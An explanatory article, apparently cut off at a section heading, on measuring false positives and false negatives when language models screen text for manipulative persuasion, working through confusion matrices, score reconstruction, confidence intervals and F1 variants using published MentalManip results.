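# False positives and false negatives when language models screen text for harmful persuasion

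## Screening text for harmful persuasion and the four possible outcomes

Harmful persuasion, or manipulation, influences people by bypassing or undermining their reasoning. People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to look for it in text. The model receives a conversation, post or message and classifies it as manipulative or not. A model used this way is a detector, whether it works from a written instruction alone or has been fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples). A flag is a detector's verdict that a text is manipulative.

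A detector can flag an innocent text, which is a false positive, or miss a manipulative one, which is a false negative. A false positive affects the writer of the innocent text, while a false negative affects the manipulator's target. A detector can have a good overall score even when one of these error rates is very high, so anyone judging it needs to know both rates.

Such detectors already have several uses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype interface that warns users when a chatbot's reply contains manipulative pressure and highlights the wording responsible. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to count manipulative cues in what Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote to participants in an experiment on public policy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point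 to Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which screen chatbot traffic for unsafe content in general. They note that if a safety classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries, it blocks legitimate requests and may drive users away.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They call it rational when it has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation influences people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a form of manipulation. They exclude coercion from manipulation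 because it forcibly restricts a person's options, and they also exclude nudging, which rearranges how a choice appears.

These definitions concern the process of influence, so a manipulative message that fails to influence anyone is still manipulative. This is convenient for automated detection, which usually has only the text and no record of its effects. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative AI practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Honest persuasion can also have bad results. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the source of the DeepMind definitions, gives the example of a person who reasons well but lacks important information. A manipulation detector should not flag that text. The same framework allows for acts that are partly rational and partly manipulative, which a yes/no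 verdict cannot represent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that "bypassing rationality" is both too broad and too narrow as a test for manipulation. Guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation fits the test well. But the test also covers much ordinary testimony, which people accept without conscious reasoning and which is hardly manipulation. A detector that applied the test literally would therefore produce false positives even if it interpreted the text accurately.

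Tone is also a poor guide to whether persuasion is harmful. In an invented exchange, Nina asks her brother Paul to lend her £500 for rent. Paul swears at her and refuses, saying that she never paid back the money from March and he is sick of it. Nina calmly replies that it is entirely up to him, but that after she gave up a whole summer to look after him, she thought he would be the last person to let her down. She adds that the landlord needs the money tonight.

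Paul's message is angry and profane, but he openly states a reason that bears on the decision. Nina's contains no insults but appeals to guilt. It also creates false urgency if the rent is really due on Friday. A reader can't tell from the exchange whether it is, and if the landlord does want the money tonight, her last sentence is just information. Guilt and false urgency are two of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues track. The others are appeals to fear, false promises, social pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or their own perception.

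A detector that went by tone would flag Paul, a false positive, and miss Nina, a false negative. Some evidence suggests that models lean this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to label dialogues manipulative when they contained profanity or other general toxicity without manipulative intent. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, read GPT-4o's written reasons for its verdicts and found that it was biased towards conflict and also treated informal or fragmented speech as a sign of manipulation. Both are informal observations of models that are now old, so they identify a kind of mistake but give little indication of how often current models make it.

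### How a language model gives a verdict

Wang and colleagues gave their models a dialogue with the instruction "Please determine if it contains elements of mental manipulation", and asked for only a yes or no. They wanted a question that real users might ask. The prompt doesn't define manipulation, so the verdict depends on what the model learned the term to mean in training.

A language model's yes/no answer is usually based on a probability. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works in a detector of toxic comments at Google. The model splits its input into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The prompt makes the next token almost certain to be "Yes" or "No", so the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The probability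 of "Yes" serves as a score, and the model outputs "Yes" when the score is above 0.5. A score near 0.5 means the case is uncertain, and a company could send it to a human rater.

The threshold of 0.5 is a default. Chegini and colleagues obtain a score from the label token in much the same way, then raise the threshold until the detector flags at most a chosen share of harmless texts, such as 1%. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags a message that scores 0.7, but one with a threshold of 0.9 does not. Raising the threshold removes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so false positives fall and false negatives rise.

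A small change to the prompt can make the score unreliable. When Mittal and colleagues removed the spaces around the markup tags in their prompt, the model became more likely to produce tokens other than "Yes" and "No", and the correlation between the score and the average human rating fell from 0.64 to −0.09.

Three styles of prompting recur in the research:

- Zero-shot prompting asks for a verdict without giving any examples.
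- Few-shot prompting puts a few labelled examples in the prompt ahead of the text.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives its verdict, with or without examples.

The examples given to a model can affect how many texts it flags. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each used two manipulative dialogues and one innocent one, while Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, used one manipulative dialogue and two innocent ones. Mittal and colleagues found that adding an example of a class can reduce the number of verdicts of that class. Their toxicity detector flagged 1,441 of 5,000 comments, but only 1,166 after they added one extremely abusive comment to the examples, apparently because the new example raised the standard for what counts as toxic. The effect resembles that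 of raising the detector's threshold, although the threshold stayed the same.

### The four outcomes and the basic measures

Researchers find a detector's errors by comparing each verdict with a reference label, normally supplied by human annotators. In an invented example, a detector screens 1,000 messages, of which 200 have the reference label "manipulative" and 800 have the label "innocent".

| | Detector flags the text | Detector does not flag it | Total |
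|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative text** | 150 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| **Innocent text** | 100 false positives (FP) | 700 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| **Total** | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The common measures are all ratios built from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
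| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are manipulative | TP / (TP + FP) | 150 / 250 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of manipulative texts that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of innocent texts that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 100 / 800 = 12.5% |
| Positive-class F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 300 / 450 = 66.7% |

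Some authors call recall "sensitivity" or the "true positive rate", and report "specificity", which is 1 minus the FPR. Precision and the FPR are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives, here 100. Those 100 messages make up 40% of the flags, which gives a precision of 60%, and one in eight of the innocent messages, which is the FPR.

Accuracy is the only measure in the table that uses all four cells. Precision leaves out everything the detector did not flag, recall leaves out the non-manipulative texts, and the FPR leaves out the manipulative ones. F1 combines precision and recall, neither of which includes TN, so the number of true negatives can change by any amount without changing F1, as Powers (2015) points out in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*.

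In the invented example, F1 stays at 66.7% when only the number of true negatives changes, but the FPR and accuracy can change a lot. If we remove all 700 true negatives, the detector flags every innocent text in the test, so its FPR is 100% and its accuracy drops to 50%. If we instead add 9,000 true negatives to the original table, the FPR is about 1% and accuracy is 98.5%.

F1 does fall when false positives rise, so it isn't blind to them. What it leaves out is how many innocent texts they came from. Powers traces the measure to information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the irrelevant documents are so numerous that nobody cares how many of them the system correctly left out. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some non-medical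 applications, but not generally in medicine, where a true negative can be a patient who avoids needless surgery. They required two things of a performance measure. Its expected value should be best when the model's probabilities are correct, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or take proper account of the costs of errors. Of the 32 measures they examined, F1 was the only one that met neither requirement. Screening people's messages seems closer to the medical case than to search, because each true negative is an innocent text that the detector left alone. (Macro and weighted F1 average in a second F1 for the innocent class, which brings TN back.)

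All five measures also depend on which texts go into the test. Akbulut and colleagues first checked their detector on clear positive and negative examples of each cue, using reference labels from university experts. Accuracy was 0.948, precision 0.928 and recall 0.938. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. This set had many edge cases and no obvious negatives. Accuracy against human labels was 0.573 and precision was 0.699.

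### The MentalManip dataset

Much of the published evidence on errors in this field is based on one dataset, MentalManip, which Wang and colleagues at Dartmouth College built from film scripts. They drew on the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which holds 220,579 conversational exchanges from 617 films. Manipulation is sparse in conversation, so they used two methods to filter the corpus for likely cases before anyone labelled it.

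One filter used a list of 175 key phrases, such as "know your place" and "you are too sensitive", taken from websites about how manipulative people talk. A dialogue passed if one of its sentences contained every token of a short phrase or at least 70% of the tokens of a long one. The filter selected 1,406 dialogues.

For the other filter, GPT-4 Turbo screened the whole corpus with a zero-shot prompt. The researchers checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 464 of them manipulative, a precision of 34%. They then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on those 1,378 corrected labels and ran it over the dialogues GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. BERT picked out 3,739 of them. After combining the results of both filters and removing duplicates and fragments, the team had 4,876 dialogues to annotate.

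Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, three to each, and 4,000 dialogues passed a quality review. The annotators often disagreed, so Wang and colleagues released two versions. One has all 4,000 dialogues and uses the majority label. The other, the consensus version, keeps only the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed. Yang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both drew on the consensus version. It contains 2,016 manipulative dialogues and 899 innocent ones, so 69% of its dialogues are manipulative, even though Wang and colleagues had to filter heavily to find manipulation at all.

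The filtering also affected which non-manipulative dialogues entered the dataset. Each contains a suspicious phrase or had been flagged by GPT-4 Turbo, so a detector's false positive rate is probably higher on them than on everyday conversation. The team also softened some of the profanity to spare the annotators, which has the opposite effect because it removes some of the wording that seems to trigger false positives. Measured recall may be too high because the dataset excludes manipulation subtle enough to escape both filters. All the dialogues are fictional, in English and between two speakers.

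MentalManip's definition of manipulation is also looser than DeepMind's. Wang and colleagues define it as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, and do not require the influence to bypass reasoning. One of their eleven techniques, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that gets people to lower their defences. A detector that followed DeepMind's definition could classify such a dialogue as rational persuasion, which would count as a false negative on MentalManip.

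## Recovering the error counts behind published scores

Researchers usually summarise a detector with precision, recall and accuracy, and often leave out the four counts behind those scores. A results table can include all three scores without giving the false positive rate, which is how often the detector flags innocent text. Readers can usually recover the counts with simple arithmetic.

### The algebra

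Precision is TP / (TP + FP). Turning the fraction upside down gives 1 + FP/TP, and the same step works for recall, so:

- FP/TP = 1/precision − 1
- FN/TP = 1/recall − 1

These two ratios give the number of each error per true positive. Accuracy then brings in the true negatives. Errors make up a share of 1 − accuracy of all the texts, which means that:

- total/TP = (FP/TP + FN/TP) / (1 − accuracy)
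- prevalence = (1/recall) / (total/TP)

The second line holds because there are 1/recall manipulative texts for every true positive. Three scores therefore determine the table's proportions but not its size, since a test set ten times as large with the same proportions would produce the same scores. Adding any one count, such as the number of false positives or the total number of texts, makes it possible to calculate the others.

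Wang and colleagues published both scores and counts for GPT-4 Turbo, so their results can be used to test the method. With a zero-shot prompt, the model had a precision of 0.788, a recall of 0.682 and an accuracy of 0.657 on 583 dialogues from the consensus version of MentalManip. The formulas give 0.269 false positives and 0.466 false negatives per true positive, or 0.735 errors in total. Dividing 0.735 by the error rate of 0.343 gives 2.144 dialogues per true positive. The 583 dialogues therefore include just under 272 true positives, 73.2 false positives, 126.8 false negatives and 111.1 true negatives. The published counts are 272, 73, 127 and 111.

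The method also reveals a discrepancy in the same paper's results for Llama-2-13B, a smaller open model, with a few-shot prompt. Only one set of counts for those 583 dialogues matches the reported scores: 364 true positives, 35 false negatives, 131 false positives and 53 true negatives. The printed table has 382, 14, 126 and 18, which add up to only 540 dialogues and don't reproduce the scores. The false positive rate is 71% with the first set of counts and 88% with the second. The numbers don't show how the mismatch arose.

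Software can run such checks automatically. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed numerical tests of whether a set of scores could have come from a test set with given class sizes, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes an open-source package for this purpose. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, point out that accuracy must lie between recall and specificity, which readers can check quickly without software. A recall of 0.90, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95 cannot all describe the same verdicts. They also warn against testing under the wrong assumptions. If researchers split their data into several parts and report the average score over the parts, a check that assumes a single test set can wrongly flag the scores as inconsistent.

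### The zero-shot GPT-4 result

Ma and colleagues ran a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo on a 30% sample of the consensus version. For the zero-shot prompt they report 187 false negatives, 96 false positives, a precision of 0.813, a recall of 0.691 and an accuracy of 0.677. They do not give the true positives, the true negatives or the number of dialogues in each class.

A recall of 0.691 means 1/0.691 − 1 = 0.447 false negatives per true positive, so 187 false negatives imply about 418 true positives. A precision of 0.813 means 0.230 false positives per true positive, so 96 false positives imply about 417. The two estimates differ because the scores are rounded. A recall that rounds to 0.691 is consistent with 418 or 419 true positives, and a precision that rounds to 0.813 is consistent with 416 to 418, so the count must be 418.

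The 283 errors make up 32.3% of the test set. Because that percentage is rounded, the test set could contain 875, 876 or 877 dialogues, with 174, 175 or 176 true negatives respectively. Only 174 is consistent with the macro F1 of 0.649 that Ma and colleagues also report.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative dialogue** | 418 | 187 | 605 |
| **Innocent dialogue** | 96 | 174 | 270 |
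| **Total** | 514 | 361 | 875 |

The rebuilt table reproduces every score in the row.

| Score | From the rebuilt table | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 418 / 514 = 0.8132 | 0.813 |
| Recall | 418 / 605 = 0.6909 | 0.691 |
| Accuracy | 592 / 875 = 0.6766 | 0.677 |
| Macro F1 | 0.6493 | 0.649 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.6867 | 0.687 |

The dataset's class sizes provide an independent check. The consensus version has 2,016 manipulative and 899 innocent dialogues, so a 30% sample that kept the two classes in proportion would contain, after rounding, 605 manipulative and 270 innocent dialogues.

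If Ma and colleagues had rounded accuracy to two decimals (0.68) instead of three, the total could have been anything from 871 to 898. Rounding creates more uncertainty as detectors improve, because the calculation divides by the error share, which shrinks. An accuracy of 0.99, rounded to two decimals, stands for an error share between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the implied size of the test set could vary threefold.

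### Counts and rates

Ma and colleagues report that the false negative rate in their pilot experiments was about double the false positive rate. They take this as a sign that the model has trouble recognising manipulation, and they designed a new prompt mainly to reduce false negatives.

The model missed 187 of 605 manipulative dialogues (31%) and wrongly flagged 96 of 270 innocent ones (36%). It made 1.95 times as many false negatives as false positives because there were more manipulative dialogues than innocent ones. If anything, it did worse on the innocent dialogues.

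False negatives outnumber false positives because the test set has 2.24 manipulative dialogues for every innocent one. A detector that erred equally often on both classes would have produced 2.24 false negatives per false positive. The observed ratio is only 1.95, so the model had a higher error rate on innocent dialogues than on manipulative ones, although Ma and colleagues read the comparison as a weakness at spotting manipulation. The word "rate" would be correct if both counts were divided by all 875 dialogues, which gives 21% for false negatives and 11% for false positives, but those figures depend on the mix of the test set as well as on the model. With the same behaviour on a set of 605 innocent and 270 manipulative dialogues, the model would make about 215 false positives and 83 false negatives.

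Wang and colleagues' counts show the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo made more false negatives (127) than false positives (73), but it missed 32% of the manipulative dialogues and flagged 40% of the innocent ones. Both test sets come from the same 2,915 dialogues and probably overlap, so this is only a partial replication. In a separate run on all 899 innocent dialogues, the model flagged 312, or 35%, a result Wang and colleagues discuss under the heading of hypersensitivity. The two papers describe GPT-4 as having opposite weaknesses, although its error rates in the two are similar.

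The misses still matter, because three in ten manipulative dialogues is a lot to overlook. Someone may have good reasons to care more about misses than about false positives, but that judgement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the counts of 187 and 96 don't measure.

### How precise the rates are

The rates of 31% and 36% come from samples, and another draw of dialogues would have given somewhat different figures. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion. For an observed proportion p out of n texts, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

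- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 96 out of 270, the interval has a centre of 35.8% and a half-width of 5.7 points. The same calculation for 187 out of 605 gives a centre of 31.0% and a half-width of 3.7 points.

| Error rate | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent dialogues flagged | 96 / 270 = 35.6% | 30.1% to 41.4% |
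| Manipulative dialogues missed | 187 / 605 = 30.9% | 27.4% to 34.7% |

The false positive rate has the wider interval mainly because it was calculated from fewer dialogues. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of dialogues, so halving it takes about four times as many.

GPT-4's false positive rate is 4.6 points higher than its miss rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +11, so these data don't establish that it errs more often on innocent dialogues. They do rule out the claim that its miss rate is double its false positive rate, since the ratio of the two is 0.87, with a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 1.06. The safest description is that the model made errors about equally often on both classes.

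All these intervals assume that the dialogues are independent. But several may come from the same film, with the same characters and writer, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

### Comparing two prompts on the same texts

Most studies in this field compare prompts on the same texts. In Ma and colleagues' study, for instance, the few-shot prompt produced 274 errors and the zero-shot prompt 283. A model that misclassifies a dialogue under one prompt tends to misclassify it under another, so the two error counts rise and fall together from sample to sample, and the difference between them varies less than a separate interval for each prompt would suggest. Checking whether those intervals overlap is therefore the wrong way to judge the difference of nine errors.

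Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, consider comparisons between a language model and a cheaper-to-run version of itself. If both get about half the items right and they differ on about 10% of them, treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. The overstatement is smaller for less similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test. Another model would need to lead it by 11 percentage points to count as significantly better in an unpaired comparison, but by 8 points in a typical paired one.

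The usual paired test for yes/no outcomes is McNemar's, from 1947. It ignores texts that both prompts get right or both get wrong, because those don't show which prompt is better. If b is the number of texts that only the first prompt gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

For Ma and colleagues' two prompts, c − b is 9, but b + c is unknown. Suppose the few-shot prompt corrected 12 dialogues (c) and spoiled 3 (b). The statistic would be 81/15 = 5.4, which is significant. If it corrected 60 and spoiled 51, the statistic would be 81/111 = 0.7, which chance alone could easily produce. Both cases agree with the published totals, so telling them apart requires the verdicts on individual dialogues.

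Occasionally the error totals are enough to show that a difference is significant. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo made 200 errors with the zero-shot prompt and 161 with the few-shot prompt. The number of dialogues it got wrong with only one of the prompts, b + c, can't exceed 361, the total if the two prompts shared no errors. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 39²/361 = 4.2, so the gain in accuracy is significant however the errors were distributed. The gain is in overall accuracy only, since false positives rose slightly, from 73 to 78. To test whether a prompt changes the false positive rate, one would apply McNemar's test to the innocent dialogues alone.

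Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also differ on many individual answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods of shrinking the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 0.58 points apart, but 9.1% of the answers were right with one method and wrong with the other, and 8.5% were the reverse. Similarly, two prompts for a manipulation detector could produce nearly the same number of errors but flag different people.

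Researchers seldom release results for individual items. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with item-level outputs for the tasks behind the claim. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data should accompany aggregate scores by default, since every test run already produces it. One exception is *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which reports Wilson intervals and McNemar tests and releases the raw scores of all 19 models on every test item.

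### When only F1 is available

Reconstruction fails if too few scores are available. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) could not rebuild the tables behind 823 of 2,456 published results, about a third, because they came with too little information.

A positive-class F1 score alone is not enough to recover the error counts. Rearranging its formula gives (FP + FN)/TP = 2 × (1/F1 − 1), which determines the number of errors per true positive but not how they divide into false positives and false negatives. F1 also leaves out true negatives, so the false positive rate and the prevalence remain unknown.

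Even when the size of each class is known, a positive-class F1 score does not determine the error counts. The zero-shot GPT-4 counts give an F1 of 0.747, but detectors with very different numbers of false positives and false negatives could get the same score on the same 605 manipulative and 270 innocent dialogues.

| Detector | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
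| Flags no innocent dialogue | 361 | 244 | 0 | 270 | 0.747 | 0% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 418 | 187 | 96 | 174 | 0.747 | 36% |
| Flags every innocent dialogue | 522 | 83 | 270 | 0 | 0.747 | 100% |

If the class sizes are known, either precision or recall would be enough to tell the three apart. If the class sizes are also missing, a reader needs precision, recall and accuracy to calculate the rates, and one count to convert those rates into numbers of texts.

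## What accuracy and each version of F1 reward and hide

A detector that flags every text without reading it would catch all 605 manipulative dialogues in Ma and colleagues' test, but it would also flag all 270 innocent ones. Its verdicts would carry no information, yet it beats GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt on two of the most common measures.

| | Flags everything | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
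| Manipulative dialogues flagged | 605 of 605 | 418 of 605 |
| Innocent dialogues flagged | 270 of 270 | 96 of 270 |
| Accuracy | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| Positive-class F1 | 0.818 | 0.747 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.565 | 0.687 |
| Macro F1 | 0.409 | 0.649 |

The accuracy result comes from the mix of the test set. GPT-4 correctly left 174 innocent dialogues alone but missed 187 manipulative ones, so it ended up with 13 more errors than the rule that flags everything. In general:

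- accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

Because 69% of the dialogues are manipulative, raising recall by one percentage point increases accuracy 2.24 times as much as lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point. A detector can therefore wrongly flag a large share of the non-manipulative dialogues and still have decent accuracy.

F1 is even more lenient toward flagging everything. If GPT-4 had missed the same 187 manipulative dialogues but flagged no innocent ones, it would have had perfect precision and caught 69% of the manipulation. Its F1 on this test set would still have been 0.8172, slightly below the 0.8176 for a rule that flags every dialogue.

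The baseline of flagging every text has an accuracy of p and a positive-class F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence. This F1 is 0.818 at a prevalence of 69%, 0.667 at 50%, 0.182 at 10% and 0.020 at 1%. An F1 of 0.75 would therefore be poor on MentalManip but very impressive on a test set where one text in a hundred is manipulative.

### Llama-2-13B against GPT-4 Turbo

The MentalManip results include a detector very close to this baseline. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama-2 models on the 899 innocent dialogues of the consensus version. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. A test with only innocent texts has no manipulation to miss, so accuracy on it is 1 minus the false positive rate. That gives 0.653 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.022 for Llama-2-13B and 0.004 for Llama-2-7B.

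The order reverses on the mixed test set of 399 manipulative and 184 innocent dialogues, where Llama-2-13B has an accuracy of 0.696 and GPT-4 Turbo has 0.657 with the same zero-shot prompt.

| | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Innocent dialogues flagged | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 399 of 399 | 184 of 184 | 399 | 0.684 |
| Llama-2-13B | 398 of 399 | 176 of 184 | 406 | 0.696 |
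| GPT-4 Turbo | 272 of 399 | 73 of 184 | 383 | 0.657 |

Llama-2-13B left nine of the 583 dialogues unflagged, and eight of those nine were innocent, so it classified only seven more dialogues correctly than flagging everything would have. GPT-4 Turbo left 111 innocent dialogues unflagged but had the lowest accuracy of the three.

Wang and colleagues point out that Llama-2-13B classifies nearly everything as manipulative, and they report its macro F1 of 0.450 beside GPT-4 Turbo's 0.629. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on seven existing datasets about toxic speech and mental health. Accuracy alone would give a strange ranking, with all seven versions above zero-shot GPT-4 Turbo. Most of them seem to have learned little beyond labeling text as manipulative, since all seven have a recall of at least 0.982 and the highest accuracy among them is 0.727.

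### Why F1 favours flagging

F1 ignores true negatives, so it can be high even when the false positive rate is very high. Flagging more text also tends to raise F1, but ignoring true negatives doesn't by itself explain why.

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged texts plus the number of manipulative texts. So:

- F1 = 2TP / (texts flagged + manipulative texts)

Suppose a detector has already flagged some texts, and the next one has a probability s of being manipulative. Flagging it adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2s to the numerator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is greater than the fraction itself, so flagging the text raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, or equivalently, if s is greater than half the current F1.

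Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a detector's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the detector can achieve. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of the texts given a probability of 0.3 are manipulative. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5. To maximise F1, a detector whose best F1 is 0.8 should flag every text above 0.4, including those between 0.4 and 0.5, which are more likely innocent than manipulative.

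A detector that can't tell the classes apart can do no better than give every text the same probability, the prevalence p. If it flags everything, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The threshold is half of that, p/(1 + p), which is always smaller than p, so every text is above it. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximises an uninformative classifier's expected F1 at any prevalence above zero. On the 605/270 mix, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.818 and flagging by coin toss would give about 0.58, although neither method uses any information about the dialogues.

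Tuning a prompt or threshold by F1 leads weak detectors to flag the most text, because the threshold that maximizes F1 is lower when a detector is worse at telling manipulation from innocent talk. If the aim is to avoid accusing people on thin evidence, weak detectors should flag the least.

Lipton and colleagues also point out that whether F1 favours flagging a text can depend on the other texts in the batch. A text with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if no other text in the batch has a higher probability. But in a large batch where every other text has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is half that, about 1/3, so the same text should not be flagged.

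F1 also changes if the classes swap roles. If the task is to find innocent texts instead, the rule that flags everything finds none, and its F1 falls from 0.818 to 0. Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error have serious consequences, and give the example of classifying tumours as benign or malignant. The usual remedy is to average the F1 scores of the two classes.

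### Micro, macro and weighted F1

There are three common ways to combine the classes. For the innocent class, an unflagged innocent dialogue is a true positive, a missed manipulative dialogue is a false positive, and a flagged innocent dialogue is a false negative. The zero-shot GPT-4 counts give one row for each class, and a third row contains their sums.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
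| Manipulative | 418 | 96 | 187 | 0.747 | 605 |
| Innocent | 174 | 187 | 96 | 0.552 | 270 |
| Both, pooled | 592 | 283 | 283 | 0.677 | 875 |

- Micro F1 applies the F1 formula to the pooled counts: 2 × 592 / (2 × 592 + 283 + 283) = 0.677.
- Macro F1 is the plain average of the two class scores: (0.747 + 0.552) / 2 = 0.649.
- Weighted F1 weights each class score by its number of texts: (605 × 0.747 + 270 × 0.552) / 875 = 0.687.

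Micro F1 is just accuracy under another name. Each wrong verdict enters the pooled row twice, once as a false positive for the class the detector chose and once as a false negative for the class the text belongs to. With C right verdicts and E wrong ones, micro F1 is 2C / (2C + 2E), or C / (C + E). Wang and colleagues print accuracy and micro F1 in separate columns with the same numbers in both, and say why. A paper that offers the two as independent evidence has counted one result twice. (The identity requires pooling over both classes.)

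Macro F1 penalizes a detector that flags everything much more heavily. Such a detector has an F1 of 0 on the innocent class, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.5 however common manipulation is. Weighted F1 has no such ceiling, because the weight of the innocent class shrinks along with its share of the texts.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) compares these measures on five formal properties and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. One property that weighted F1 lacks is monotonicity, which means that a right verdict should never lower the score and a wrong one should never raise it. For example, a detector that flags 622 of 900 manipulative texts and 36 of 100 innocent ones has a weighted F1 of 0.748. If it then judges 50 more innocent texts correctly, its accuracy rises from 0.686 to 0.701, but its weighted F1 falls to 0.744, because the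 added texts give more weight to the class with the lower F1.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Unfortunately, "macro F1" can mean two different things. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both of these in the literature:

- averaged F1: compute F1 for each class, then take the mean
- F1 of averages: take the mean precision and the mean recall over the classes, then compute F1 from those two means

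The F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1, and the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can reach 0.5. The gap is largest when a detector is heavily biased towards one label, the failure people usually hope macro F1 will expose.

MentalManip's zero-shot counts show how much can depend on the choice.

| | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
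|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.450 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.629 | 0.635 |

GPT-4 Turbo is far ahead of Llama-2-13B by averaged F1, which Wang and colleagues report, but the two are nearly tied by the F1 of averages. Llama-2-13B labeled only nine dialogues innocent, eight of them correctly, so its precision on the innocent class is 0.89 but its recall is 0.04. Averaged F1 combines those two numbers into an F1 of 0.08 for that class before averaging across classes. The F1 of averages instead starts by averaging the 0.89 with the precision on the manipulative class, and the 0.04 with a near-perfect recall on that class. Both averages are middling, which hides the very low recall on innocent dialogues.

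Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. Opitz later reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. Macro F1 was the most common measure, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for whatever measure they used. One team in a 2023 competition trained and validated its system with one version of macro F1 and learned afterwards that the organisers had scored entries with the other.

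Throughout the comparisons below, macro F1 means averaged F1.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

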